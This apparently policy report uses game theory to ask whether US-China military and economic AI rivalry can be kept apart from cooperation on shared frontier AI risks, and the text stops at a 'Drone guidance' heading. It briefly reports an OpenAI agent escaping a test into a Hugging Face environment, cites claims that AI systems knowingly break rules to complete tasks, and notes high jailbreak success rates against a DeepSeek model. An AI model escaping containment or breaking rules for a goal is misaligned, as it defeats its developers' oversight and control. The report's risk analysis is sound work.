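# Separating Military and Economic AI Competition from the Shared Risks of Frontier AI

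## Two contests between rival AI powers

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and each wants the military and economic strength it can bring. Both also have reason to fear it, because a sufficiently capable AI system that escaped its developers' control could harm both countries, whichever one built it. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments would hold talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, but their dispute over chips continued.

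The United States and China are competing for relative position in AI. According to Colin Kahl in Foreign Affairs (2026), American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10 percent. The United States restricts exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to maintain this gap. Brundage and Werner judge in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025) that these controls have slowed China down but will not stop it from building very powerful AI. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that in autumn 2025 China imposed "extreme" new export controls of its own on the rare earths needed to make chips.

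Two states that treat each other this way over chips may still be able to show restraint over the systems that might endanger both, depending on whether they are in one contest or two.

### What each side wants, and what both fear

Near-term competition is rivalry over the military and economic uses of AI systems that exist or are close to existing. For example, an army whose targeting software finds enemy vehicles in drone video within seconds has an edge over one whose analysts need ten minutes, but it loses that edge once the enemy installs equally good software. Market share works the same way, because a ministry in a third country that runs its services on a Chinese model is not running them on an American one.

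Frontier development means building the most capable general AI systems and their successors. The typical danger is that a system escapes its developers' control. In a small case in 2026, an agent (an AI model that takes actions by itself) built by the American company OpenAI reportedly got out of a test and into an environment of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center in Beijing, cites the incident as a reason for the two governments to keep talking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites reports of it as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules when that helps them complete a task.

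A far more capable system that behaved in this way, and that nobody could shut down, could cause a shared catastrophe, meaning a disaster that would harm both rivals whichever of them caused it. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, uses two examples to distinguish local risks from shared ones. A self-driving car that malfunctions in Shenzhen or San Francisco does local damage that local law can deal with, whereas a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon endangers people everywhere.

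The likelihood of the worst case is disputed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a state that raced with ordinary precautions is the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It bases this figure on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers, depending on the question, put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10 percent or more. That is a reasonable reading of the surveys, but surveys are weak evidence about an event that has never happened.

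### Relative and absolute gains

A state's absolute gains are what it gets from an arrangement, and its relative gains are how much more or less it gets than its rival. Suppose a common standard for testing AI models is worth 5 to the United States and 8 to China. Either government would sign if it looked only at absolute gains. If the United States looked only at relative gains, it would refuse, because it would end up 3 behind China. Two governments that both looked only at relative gains could never agree on anything, since whatever put one ahead would put the other behind by the same amount.

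Most governments presumably fall somewhere in between. Suppose Washington subtracts a fraction k of China's gain from its own. It then signs if 5 − 8k is above zero, which means k is below 0.625. Now suppose a catastrophe costs each country 100. Counted the same way, Washington's loss is 100 − 100k, which is 100 when k is 0, 50 when k is 0.5, and nothing when k is 1. No real government is indifferent to a disaster that ruins both countries equally, but the arithmetic shows why a bitter rivalry is bad for safety. It makes unequal deals harder to sign, and it leads governments to give less weight to the danger those deals are meant to prevent.

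The same event can have both kinds of effect. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry and also said Americans would benefit from the more efficient methods, as Brundage and Werner point out.

A technology is dual use when it has both civilian and military applications. Issue linkage means making conduct or agreement on one issue depend on another, as Beijing would do if it refused to discuss AI accidents until Washington relaxed its chip controls. The two contests are strictly separable only if a state's actions in one change neither its options nor its best choice in the other.

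### Three games

Game theorists describe situations like this with payoff tables. In the tables below, each state either holds back on frontier AI development or pushes ahead. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the United States, the second is the payoff to China, and higher is better.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pushing whatever the other does:

| | China holds back | China pushes |
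|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US pushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by pushing and 3 by holding back. If China pushes, the United States gets 2 by pushing and 1 by holding back. China faces the same payoffs, so both push and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both held back. Better communication does not help here, because each side would break a promise to hold back even if it were certain that the other would keep its promise.

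Chicken differs in one respect: a race between the two is the worst outcome for both.

| | China holds back | China pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **US pushes** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

A state now wants to push ahead if its rival holds back, and to hold back if its rival pushes ahead. This gives an advantage to whichever state first looks unstoppable, so there is a risk that both will try to look that way.

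In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to push if the other pushes. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the game a trust dilemma and argue that a race to superintelligence has this shape. These are their numbers:

| | China holds back | China pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US pushes** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their own table has the two mixed cells the other way round. Read in the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, it would make holding back the better choice in every case, which contradicts their text.)

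In a stag hunt, a state's best choice depends on how far it trusts its rival. Let p be the probability that China holds back. The United States can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from pushing. Holding back has the higher expected payoff when p exceeds one ninth, so even a rather suspicious government would hold back. The threshold is this low because the payoff for joint restraint is as large as 10. With payoffs of 4 for joint restraint, 3 for pushing alone, 2 for a race and 1 for holding back alone, p would have to exceed one half.

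The main question is therefore which game the two countries are playing, and the answer may change as their fears change. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the game can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending mainly on how a state weighs the harm of losing control against the advantage of winning.

### One contest or two?

Many people who work on the subject think rivals can compete and still keep common safety baselines. Christina Knight and Scott Singer (2026) argue for this in Foreign Affairs' *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, pointing to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for every sale but follow the same safety standards. They begin with why Americans should care about Chinese safeguards. According to US government research they cite, one of DeepSeek's models accepts malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models do, and standard tricks for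 getting around safeguards work on it 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American systems. Anyone anywhere can use such a model to attack targets in either country. Knight and Singer therefore want the two governments to agree on a short list of severe global dangers and on ways to test for them. The governments would share their methods for finding risks but not their findings.

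Castro similarly argues in China Daily that "competition in capabilities does not preclude cooperation on guardrails." He proposes that researchers from both countries report incidents to one another and run joint exercises in which they try to misuse advanced models. Brundage and Werner call for a "dual-track strategy" in which the United States keeps trying to lead while negotiating with China over catastrophic risks. Fudan University in Shanghai has published a similar Chinese argument for guardrails under competition, provided that neither side writes the standards and leaves the other to submit to inspection. The two governments seem to share some worries. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds four dangers that recur in policy documents across very different political systems: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological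 and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control.

Some of these proposals require little restraint. Knight and Singer say that reducing risk does not mean slowing innovation, and Castro expects the competition to build more capable systems to continue. Both proposals would add common tests and safeguards without slowing the race. Katzke and Futerman go further and want neither country to build superintelligence for now. They think this is compatible with ordinary rivalry because a country can pursue a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence. Evidence that rivals can share testing methods supports the first two proposals but has little bearing on Katzke and Futerman's.

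The opposing view is that one technology serves both purposes, so the same logic governs both. The best premise for this view is Sullivan's contrast between AI and nuclear technology. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons also share a technology, but a fairly clear line separates them, and international inspectors have long experience of policing it. With AI, the same model that speeds up research and economic growth can also help to deliver lethal effects. If that is right, a state that holds back on frontier development for the sake of safety also gives up some military and economic strength, which its rival would welcome and have no reason to match. GCSP's list of dangers hints at this overlap because it includes cyberattacks, which, according to the same article, hostile states already use frontier models to automate. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025)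 warns that safety technology is frequently dual use, so even safety research may not be neutral.

Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement of the single-contest view, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Sullivan does not go that far; he thinks dual use makes the rivalry harder to manage but wants senior officials to talk about the risks anyway. Brundage and Werner concede that competition and safety are "deeply intertwined" in practice.

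The single-contest argument is weakest where it infers that military and economic competition follow the same logic because both use the same models. That inference assumes that a state that falls behind at the frontier will soon lose a great deal of power. Katzke and Futerman give a reason to doubt this assumption. A country might draw its strength from spreading good AI through its economy rather than from building the best system first. Holding back at the frontier might then do it little harm, though it could be ruinous if the most capable system quickly gives its owner better weapons and faster growth.

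### Why airliners are an easy case

An air crash kills the people on board and damages the manufacturer, but it does not shift the balance of power between the United States and Europe. A safety rule that delays new airliners from both Boeing and Airbus by a year costs the firms money and does not change that balance either. The governments are also allies, and each can keep an unsafe airliner out of its own market. Both firms also build military aircraft, which the common civil standards exclude. This is possible because regulators can tell a fighter from an airliner.

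Suppose instead that each new airliner also helped its maker's government break codes, design weapons and run factories. A year's delay would then concern defense ministries, and each government might want to know whether the other was really waiting. Frontier AI is more like this imaginary airliner than a real one, though how much more is an open question.

The comparison shows that fierce commercial rivals can accept common rules. It suits the measures that Knight and Singer propose, such as agreed testing procedures, because those barely reduce either side's lead. It does not support the larger claim that military rivals would slow down together. Castro's own precedent is better evidence for that claim, since the American and Soviet scientists who worked together on reactor safety belonged to enemy states, but the distinction Sullivan draws between reactors and weapons made their cooperation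 easier.

### Four possible ties

Four things might make near-term competition and frontier development a single contest. The most direct is a change in payoffs. If advancing the frontier also brings a military or economic lead, the incentive to advance it grows, and a stag hunt can become a prisoner's dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's hypothetical example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance no better than catastrophe, it will choose to build superintelligence.

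The two contests are also linked because they rely on the same chips and models. Chips that train a frontier model can also run targeting software or a commercial service, and the finished model has many military and economic uses. A limit meant for one contest may therefore constrain the other.

The two contests could become linked, even where their aims differ, because each power has difficulty seeing what the other is doing. Sullivan notes that missiles and warheads have signatures that outsiders can detect and count, while algorithms do not. A government that cannot see whether its rival is holding back may assume the worst. Closer inspection could expose military and commercial secrets.

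Governments can create the last tie themselves, through bargaining. Washington could offer chips in return for restraint, or Beijing could walk out of safety talks over a new export control. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping export controls out of the talks entirely, so that negotiators can stick to technical dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons-related misuse.

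## How the two sets of payoffs combine

The United States and China compete in the near term over drones, chips and software sales, and each also decides whether to push ahead with frontier development. The most direct possible link between the two contests is a change in payoffs. Without this link, each government's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the two contests, and it can combine any choice in one with any choice in the other.

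### When payoffs simply add

A pair of strategies is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither state can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the payoffs add together, the choices are independent, and the states play only once, a combined pair of strategies is stable exactly when it is stable in each contest alone.

To prove this, suppose conduct in each contest is stable on its own. A state that changes its conduct in one contest gains nothing there and does not affect the other. If it changes both at once, its total gain is the sum of the two separate gains, neither of which is above zero, so the combination is stable. Now suppose conduct in one contest is not stable. Some state could then gain by changing its conduct there and leaving the other contest alone, so the combination is not stable either.

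For an example, give near-term competition the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, with competing in place of pushing, and give the frontier the payoffs of Katzke and Futerman's stag hunt. Both states compete, and both hold back at the frontier. These are the options of the United States if China does not change course:

| The United States | Near-term payoff | Frontier payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
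| competes and holds back (no change) | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| stops competing and holds back | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| competes and pushes | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| stops competing and pushes | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Any change would lower its payoff, and China faces the same payoffs. Two bitter rivals can therefore compete as hard as they like over drones while both hold back at the frontier. Both would do better, at 13 each (3 + 10), if they also stopped competing over drones, but either could then get 14 (4 + 10) by competing alone.

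The result shows only that rivalry in one contest need not prevent restraint in the other, which is what people who cite Boeing and Airbus have in mind. It does not predict restraint, because competing and pushing, which gives each side 3 (2 + 1), is also stable. The result fails if a limit on chips for frontier models also takes chips away from the army, because the two choices are then no longer independent. It also covers only a single round, whereas states that meet repeatedly can punish conduct in one contest with action in the other, as in issue linkage.

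### Adding the spillover

Pushing at the frontier may also bring a military and economic lead over a rival that holds back. The spillover, m, is the value of that lead. The model below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are not estimates.

Each state either holds back or pushes. If both hold back, each gets 0. The chance of catastrophe is q1 if only one state pushes and q2 if both do, and each state loses D in a catastrophe. A state that pushes alone gains the lead, worth m, and its rival loses m. It also gains b from benefits that take nothing from the rival, such as new medicines. If both push, their gains cancel and only the risk of catastrophe remains.

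| | China holds back | China pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −m − q1·D, b + m − q1·D |
| **US pushes** | b + m − q1·D, −m − q1·D | −q2·D, −q2·D |

If China holds back, the United States should hold back as long as b + m is less than q1·D. Here it weighs all the danger it would create by pushing against everything it would gain. If China pushes, the United States should still hold back as long as m is less than (q2 − q1)·D. China has already created most of the danger, so the United States weighs only the extra danger from a second pusher against the cost of falling behind.

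If D is 100, b is 5, q1 is 10 percent and q2 is 20 percent, restraint is the best reply to a restrained rival when m is below 5, and to a pushing rival when m is below 10. In the last row of this table, q2 is 12 percent instead.

| m | q2 | Lone pusher gets | Its restrained rival gets | Each gets if both push | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | −2 | −13 | −20 | restraint is best whatever the rival does |
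| 7 | 20% | 2 | −17 | −20 | chicken |
| 12 | 20% | 7 | −22 | −20 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 12% | −2 | −13 | −12 | stag hunt |

In every row, both states do better with joint restraint than with a race, but joint restraint is stable only in the two rows where m is 3.

Restraint is more fragile in the stag hunt than in the first row, even though a race is less dangerous. A second state pushing now adds only 2 points of expected loss, less than the lead of 3 it would concede by holding back, so a state that expects its rival to push does better by pushing too. It should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above one third.

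With these numbers, the game changes from secure restraint to a prisoner's dilemma as m rises. In between, it is chicken if q2 is above 15 percent and a stag hunt if q2 is below that. The difference matters to a negotiator because in a stag hunt, a state that proves it is holding back removes its rival's reason to push, while in chicken it shows the rival that it can push safely.

A spillover does not automatically merge the two contests. When m is 3 and q2 is 20 percent, the spillover links them too weakly to change what either state does. A large m can change what they do, and its size will depend partly on near-term competition, since a lead over a state is worth little if there is no quarrel with it. Suppose m is 12 while the two countries compete for military advantage and would be 3 if they stopped. Their conduct in the near-term contest then determines whether they push at the frontier,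 so the contests are no longer separable.

### When a state also counts its rival's losses

A concern for relative gains makes the spillover more harmful. A state that subtracts k times its rival's result from its own discounts a shared loss L to L(1 − k). It also counts the lead m for more than its face value, because the lead raises its own result and lowers its rival's. The condition for holding back against a restrained rival becomes

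b + (1 + k)m < (1 − k)·q1·D

and the condition for holding back against a pushing rival becomes

(1 + k)m + kb < (1 − k)·(q2 − q1)·D.

In the safest case, where m is 3 and q2 is 20 percent, the type of game depends on k. If k is 0.2, the first condition fails because 8.6 exceeds 8, but the second holds because 4.6 is below 8, so the game is chicken. If k rises to 0.5 with the same technology, both conditions fail because 9.5 and 7 both exceed 5, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The first condition already fails when k passes about 0.15, which is not a high level of hostility.

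Political scientists have argued about the size of k since Joseph Grieco's 1988 article *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*. No world government protects a state from its partners, so on Grieco's account it has to consider whether a partner that gains more today could use that gain against it later. Grieco's formula takes the state's own payoff and subtracts k times the amount by which the rival's payoff exceeds it. An equal loss leaves no gap, so it counts at face value, while a one-sided gain is multiplied by 1 + k. Once k is rescaled, the two formulas rank every option the same way. Grieco expected k to be larger toward an old adversary than toward an ally, larger in security than in economics, and larger where gains convert easily into power. These conditions fit the United States and China in AI rather well.

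Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that this concern about relative gains is a serious obstacle mainly when two states face each other alone. In a larger group, a state that turns down good deals for fear that one partner will gain more falls behind all the others. His argument is only modestly reassuring for AI, because American and Chinese firms control most of the world's AI computing power, which brings the competition close to the two-state case.

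Robert Powell's article of the same year, *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, is more useful. In Powell's model, states care only about their own outcomes. A gap hurts them when the state that is ahead can exploit it by force, but if war is too costly, the gap does not stop them from cooperating. Nuclear weapons make war between the United States and China extremely costly, which should keep k low unless AI could let one side disarm the other. Powell's approach also guards against counting the danger of a stronger rival twice, once in m and again in a large k.

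### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

In the model above, a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier. If D rises from 100 to 1,000 and the probabilities stay the same, joint restraint is stable for any m below 95 instead of 5. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

The setting is a race between two states to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. AGI is worth V, and deploying it costs I. With probability π the system is safe. The state that deploys first, the leader, then keeps a share 1 − S of the value and the follower gets S. With probability 1 − π the system causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The expected payoffs are:

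Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. A state that asks whether it would rather lead or follow sets the two payoffs equal, and the term cancels. What remains is (1 − 2S)πV = I, so a state prefers to lead once V exceeds the preemption threshold:

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

D does not appear in it. D does appear in the answer to a different question, whether deployment is worth its risks at all. The leader's payoff is above zero only if V exceeds the break-even threshold:

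(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Let I be 10, π be 0.8 and S be 0, so that the winner takes everything.

| Loss from catastrophe (D) | Preemption threshold | Break-even threshold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 250 |

Tan calls the gap the "suicide region" because a state whose V falls inside it deploys even though it expects a negative payoff. (The gap's width is the break-even threshold minus the preemption threshold. Tan subtracts in the reverse order, which would make the width negative.) If V is 20 and D is 100, the leader expects −14 and the follower −20. If D is 1,000 instead, they expect −194 and −200. The leader's payoff is 6 higher in both cases, but both states would get 0 if neither deployed.

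In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that refrains from a first strike normally avoids the disaster, so its payoff from waiting is about 0. In Tan's version of that choice, the threshold for striking first is (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which rises with D, from 37.5 to 262.5 on the same numbers. Fear of the disaster restrains a nuclear power because it can avoid the disaster by not striking.

The incentive to lead grows if each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Leading then has an added benefit of D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If a state puts its own probability at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, and D is 100, the premium is 10. That covers the whole cost of deployment and lowers the preemption threshold to 0. A larger D then speeds up the race. The reverse case gets less attention, but a state that thought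 its rival was more careful would have reason to let it go first.

Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, because it would only raise estimates of D. A remedy has to treat the leader and the follower differently. One option is a penalty that only the leader pays for an unsafe deployment. To make the leader weigh the harm to both states, the penalty would have to be 2D, or 200 in the example, and Tan accepts that nobody could put up that much collateral against a global catastrophe. Another option is to give the follower a share of the prize. With D at 100, a share of 0.4 closes the gap by putting both thresholds at 62.5. With D at 1,000, the share would have to be about 0.49. Rivals would also need a way to make the promise to share binding.

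The algebra is right, but the conclusion needs two strong assumptions. The first is that the rival will deploy if this state does not, because the comparison includes only leading and following, and following means that the rival has gone ahead. The second is that a state's own restraint cannot lower the risk. In the spillover model, this means that the rival pushes regardless and q2 is no higher than q1. The condition for holding back is then that m is less than zero times D, which no value of D can satisfy unless m is negative.

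Tan's own account of safety research shows how much the second assumption leaves out. The probability of safe deployment, π, is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on research and λ is how quickly research raises that probability. If the research so far has brought π to 0.8, doubling the time would bring it to 0.96 and, with D at 100, reduce the expected loss from 20 to 4. Two states that both waited would get that benefit, but the comparison of leader with follower omits it because it covers only a single moment. Tan leaves the value of waiting to future research.

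### A rival that might also hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, allows for a rival that holds back. In its model, two countries each choose either a baseline path to AGI or an accelerated one that puts speed ahead of reducing risk. Exactly one country will build AGI. That country gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both incur an expected loss of c.

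Against a rival on the baseline path, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x and brings the cost c. So it accelerates if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and otherwise stays on the baseline path. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The left side is 0.2 × 80, or 16. If c is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 20, joint restraint is stable. Abraham and colleagues summarize this as a comparison between the risk and the first-mover advantage, but the formula is kinder to restraint than that. The full advantage here is 80, and a cost of just over 16 is enough, because acceleration buys only a better chance of winning.

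If a rival accelerates, a country bears c whatever it does, so c cancels, as in Tan's model, and the country should accelerate too. The two papers therefore give the same best reply to an accelerating rival, but they differ on whether to take such a rival as given. Tan responds that the RAND paper describes the choice before a race begins, while the newer model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is the default. This seems a fair account of the difference. If so, an agreement has its best chance while neither side is close to deployment, and fear of catastrophe will do less and less to sustain restraint once one side is about to deploy.

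In the RAND model, a second accelerating country adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues dismiss chicken as unrealistic because in their model it would require something strange, such as a better chance of winning for the slower country. But if a second accelerating country does add danger, as with m at 7 above, chicken appears without any strange assumptions. They list the omission of this added danger among their limitations and say that including it could change the game.

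A second version of their model brings near-term returns into the frontier decision. AGI may take many rounds to arrive, and until then each country earns something from partial progress. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Joint restraint is stable, for countries that choose one path and keep to it, if

(1 − p)·((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < p·(C − F)

where C is what each country earns per round if both stay on the baseline path and F is what a lone accelerator earns. Keep the earlier numbers with c at 20, so that restraint has a margin of 4, and suppose that acceleration earns 1 more per round. If AGI has a 30 percent chance of arriving in each round, the expected wait is a little over two rounds, the extra earnings come to about 2.3, and restraint survives. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected wait is nine rounds, the extra earnings come to 9, and restraint fails.

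Small commercial and military gains can thus add up to a large m when the dangerous system is a long way off. Abraham and colleagues list a long wait among the factors that help cooperation. It helps if cautious development yields more in the meantime, but it hurts cooperation if acceleration yields more.

### What the models assume about the prize

Much of the remaining disagreement concerns m. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, is pessimistic about it. In Root's model, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other because each does better by sabotage whatever the other does. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Root finds conditions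 in which the two might cooperate only when the model also includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate through misuse, misalignment or proliferation. Likewise, in the spillover model, a weapon that transforms the balance of power is a very large m, which only a very large expected loss can outweigh.

Katzke and Futerman assume an m at least as large, because in their analysis superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, including the ability to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. They still conclude that the game is a stag hunt, because the same assumption makes superintelligence more dangerous to pursue, so q1 and D rise with m. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished. A decisive advantage would also require capabilities to grow extremely fast, which is when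 developers are most likely to lose control. Even if the project succeeded, whoever ran the system would have enough power to overturn American democracy.

Their assumption that states are defensive matters just as much. A defensive state wants above all to survive and has little interest in ruling its rival, so taking the lead benefits it far less than falling behind harms it. Suppose a state that pushes alone gains 3 from its lead, its restrained rival loses 60, and the other numbers stay the same (D at 100, b at 5, q1 at 10 percent and q2 at 20 percent). Pushing against a restrained rival brings a gain of 8 but an expected loss of 10, so a state holds back. Holding back against a pushing rival avoids an expected loss of 10 but brings a loss of 60, so a state pushes. The game is therefore a stag hunt, even though losing the race would be terrible.

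Katzke and Futerman may well have the right game, but it demands much more trust than their payoff table suggests. If the state left behind loses 60, holding back is worthwhile only when the chance that the rival will also hold back exceeds 96 percent, compared with one in nine in their table. They would reply that a race between two superintelligence projects would be close to ruinous. If q2 is 60 percent, the required chance falls to about 83 percent. That is still high because their table scores being left behind at 0 and a race at 1, whereas a decisive military advantage should make being left behind far worse than a race.

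Roussel and colleagues make the prize adjustable. If the race ends safely, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. The winner takes everything when W is 1, and it does not matter who wins when W is 0. Losing control brings a loss of C, which may be larger than 1. A state that pauses in this model can still win later with a safe system. Racing improves a state's odds of winning but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins.

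The paper gives no figures for two equally capable rivals, but they can be calculated from its formulas. With W at 1 and the paper's measure of technological uncertainty at 0.1, racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent and creates a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. A joint pause is stable once C exceeds about 1.6, and pausing is best whatever the rival does once C exceeds about 8.9. Between those thresholds, the game is a stag hunt rather than chicken, because a second racer raises the risk of catastrophe only from about 12 to 15 percent. If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

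So a joint pause can be stable even when the winner takes everything, if a government regards losing control as at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. A government that took extinction seriously would easily meet that condition. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving towards this view, citing the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks, and the safety institutes that followed. This is weak evidence about C, since signing a declaration requires governments to give up very little.

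The results change if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. It gains so little from racing that it will join a mutual pause at any positive C, and once C exceeds about 1.4 it will pause even if the other state races. The laggard will join a mutual pause only if C exceeds about 3.6. When C is between these values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome the paper calls "Subversion". If the American lead in computing power reflects a real lead at the frontier, China would be harder to persuade to pause than the United States.

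In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the assumption that the prize for winning is large. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise it in three steps, cautioning that only the order of the payoffs is meaningful.

| Version | Neither races | Racing alone | Both race | Not racing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
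| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, since racing alone still scores 4 against 3 for joint restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about the prize remove the advantage of racing alone, which makes the final version a stag hunt. A state might have to be many steps ahead of its rival before it could dominate it, and the rival can steal models, copy them or sabotage the leader's work before the gap grows that wide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have made a stronger case by applying the dangers of racing to a lone racer, which can also lose control of its system, and not only to the outcome in which both states race. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, has a related doubt about the prize, which is that a state that built AGI first would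 still have to turn it into wealth and power.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's other argument is about how the rival will behave, which Tan takes as given. They decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think this certainty is unrealistic, because racing persuades the rival that it must race too, while restraint makes the rival less likely to race. In 2025 they saw no real race to AGI between governments, because states were investing little in frontier systems, talent still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models.

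Influence of this kind can matter even in a prisoner's dilemma. If m is 12 and China is certain to push whenever the United States does, pushing gives the United States −20. Holding back gives it −22 if China pushes anyway and 0 if China also holds back, so restraint is the better choice if it creates more than a one in eleven chance of Chinese restraint. But on the same numbers, China gets 7 by pushing against a restrained United States and 0 by holding back. It would hold back in response only if it expected the United States to notice a push and reverse course in time, or if it valued the prize at less than 12.

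## How much military and economic power depends on the most capable systems

A state that holds back on frontier development keeps its existing models and can go on putting them into drones, offices and factories. It gives up only the difference between those models and the better ones its rival builds. A reasonable way to estimate the spillover m is therefore to assess, for each use, how much a frontier model adds over one that is a year old.

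The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.

### From chips to uses

Anthropic, an American AI company, sells its Claude models to businesses. Claude has also run inside a US military targeting system, and Anthropic's researchers use it to build its successors. For all three uses, Anthropic first obtains chips, electricity and data, trains a general model, and then trains it further to follow instructions and operate software. Someone who saw only these steps could not tell what the model was for. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that chips that run climate models can also run simulations for war planning, and that a model that helps with medical diagnosis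 could help with battlefield triage.

Military and commercial uses of a model diverge after training. A business usually reaches the model over the internet and connects it to its own documents. An army needs the model on a classified network, linked to its sensors and databases, and has to test it under conditions that businesses don't face. Hickey calls the burden of this adaptation the "convertibility cost". The researchers who built the model bear almost none of it, since they can use a new version before anyone outside the company has seen it.

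A new model therefore tends to speed up AI research first, then reach businesses, and then the military. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre complain that American security agencies lack early access to the newest models and buy slowly, while China's policy of civil-military fusion helps it turn commercial technology into military capability. Such delays can cancel a lead. If American models were seven months ahead, but the Pentagon took a year to put a new model into service and the Chinese military took five months, both militaries would be using models a year behind the American frontier.

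### How far Chinese models trail

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. China has remained a great power throughout, so a state can evidently tolerate a lag of several months. But China kept developing its models, and a state that stopped would fall further behind every month.

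Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models from Stanford University's AI Index. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6 percent, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3 percent by October. These percentages may describe much the same gap as the seven-month estimate, though they sound much smaller. On Epoch AI's index, seven months of progress at 14 points a year is about 8 points, or 5 percent of the roughly 152 points that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored in December 2025.

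The gap may now be growing again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months, as Chinese companies face export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Mowshowitz (2026), citing the analyst Peter Wildeford in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that published comparisons leave out the models that American companies use internally and have not released. American developers are therefore probably further ahead than the published figures suggest, although an army benefits from an unreleased model only if it has access to it.

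### Drone guidance

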